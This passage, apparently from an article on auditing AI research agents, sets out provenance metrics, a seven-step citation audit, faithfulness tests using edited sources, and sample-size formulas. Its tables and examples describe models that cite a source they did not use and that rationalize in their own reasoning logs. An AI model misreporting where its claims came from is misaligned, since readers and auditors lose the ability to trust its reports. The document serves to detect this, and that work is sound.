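Editing copies of the sources so that each gives a different value could help show which one the model used. If the trial now gives seven minutes and the review gives eleven, and the model answers eleven but cites the trial, that suggests it didn't take the figure from the source it cited. This isn't conclusive, because the conflict may change which source the model uses. A log of which sources the model opened would provide further evidence.

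### What a system has to log

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes four measures of how easily someone can audit a research agent's report. The last column uses an invented report on velorast with ten claims and twelve citations.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete recorded path to their sources ÷ all claims | 8 / 10 = 0.80 |
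| Provenance soundness | Citations whose support score exceeds a threshold ÷ all citations | 9 / 12 = 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all such conflicts | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
| Audit effort | Minutes an expert spends checking a sample ÷ claims in the sample | 30 / 5 = 6 minutes |

To calculate these, the system has to keep three kinds of records:

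- for each source, an identifier, its DOI or web address, the excerpt used and the time of retrieval
- for each reasoning step, what the model inferred, the type of inference and which model made it
- for each claim, its wording and its place in the report

Links between the records show whether one supports, contradicts, refines or is a prerequisite for another. Each supporting link also has a strength from 0 to 1.

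Provenance soundness is a form of citation precision. Contradiction transparency covers something that ordinary support checks miss, but only for the sources the agent retrieved, so an agent that never found the six critical papers on β amyloid could still get a perfect score.

None of the four measures tests faithfulness. If the model writes its own record of its reasoning, it can rationalize in that record just as it can in a citation. Rasheed and colleagues reject systems that an auditor can check only by rerunning experiments, because checking should take much less work than producing the report. That standard is reasonable for checking whether a source supports a claim, but testing faithfulness requires running the model again. The log should therefore also include the exact prompt, the full retrieved passages, the model version and the settings.

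### An audit that a team could run

A team that wants to know how well its system cites could proceed like this:

1. Collect questions that users have actually asked, and save the system's answers together with its logs.
2. Have people answer the same questions with access to the same sources but without a language model.
3. Draw claims at random from both sets, and remove formatting that reveals who wrote them.
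4. Obtain the full text of every cited source. Count texts that nobody can obtain separately, not as errors.
5. Have two raters grade each claim without seeing each other's grades or a judge model's verdict. Report their agreement, and let a third person settle disagreements.
6. If a source took the claim from an earlier work, follow it back to the original and record whether the original supports it.
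7. Rerun the system with edited passages to test faithfulness.

The sixth step can detect laundering because a claim may match the cited review but not the trial behind it. The seventh step applies only to the machine's answers, and raters can't replace it by reading more carefully. When Abbas and colleagues asked three people whether answers came from the passages or from the model's memory, pairwise agreement (kappa) was only 0.49 to 0.60.

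The team should report four scores separately, because a citation can fail on any one of them:

| Case | Existence | Standing | Support | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invented the trial | Fails | | | |
| The model reported a retracted trial correctly | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The model misread nine minutes as nineteen | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The model remembered nine minutes and cited the trial | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

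A source has standing if it has not been retracted or seriously corrected by the day of the answer. The third case passes on faithfulness because the claim did come from the trial.

To test faithfulness, the team should reuse the saved passages, since a new search could bring back the original fact. It should first repeat the run without any edits, because answers can change by chance. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol switched between right and wrong on 3% of the comparison questions when given identical inputs. The team can then make the same slight change to the fact in every copy to find out whether the claim came from the passages at all, and finally give each copy a different value.

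The number of claims depends on how precise the result has to be. For an expected error rate *p* and a margin *m*, a 95% confidence interval requires about

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*²

claims. With an error rate of 17%, as in medical papers, and a margin of 3 percentage points, this gives

*n* = 3.84 × 0.17 × 0.83 / 0.03² ≈ 602

or about 600 claims. The human comparison set needs another 600, and the margin for the difference between the two error rates is then about 4 points.

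The formula is for independent claims, but claims from the same report often share sources and mistakes. If the team draws *k* claims from each report and errors within a report have a correlation of *r*, it needs 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r* times as many claims. With five claims per report and a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 840 claims instead of 600. Drawing one claim from each of 600 reports avoids the problem, though the team should then give more weight to claims from longer reports.

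At 15 checks an hour, two raters would need 80 hours between them for 600 claims, or 160 hours with the human set. Medical papers would probably take longer. With only 150 claims, the margin of error grows to 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish an error rate of 17% from 40%, but not from 12%.
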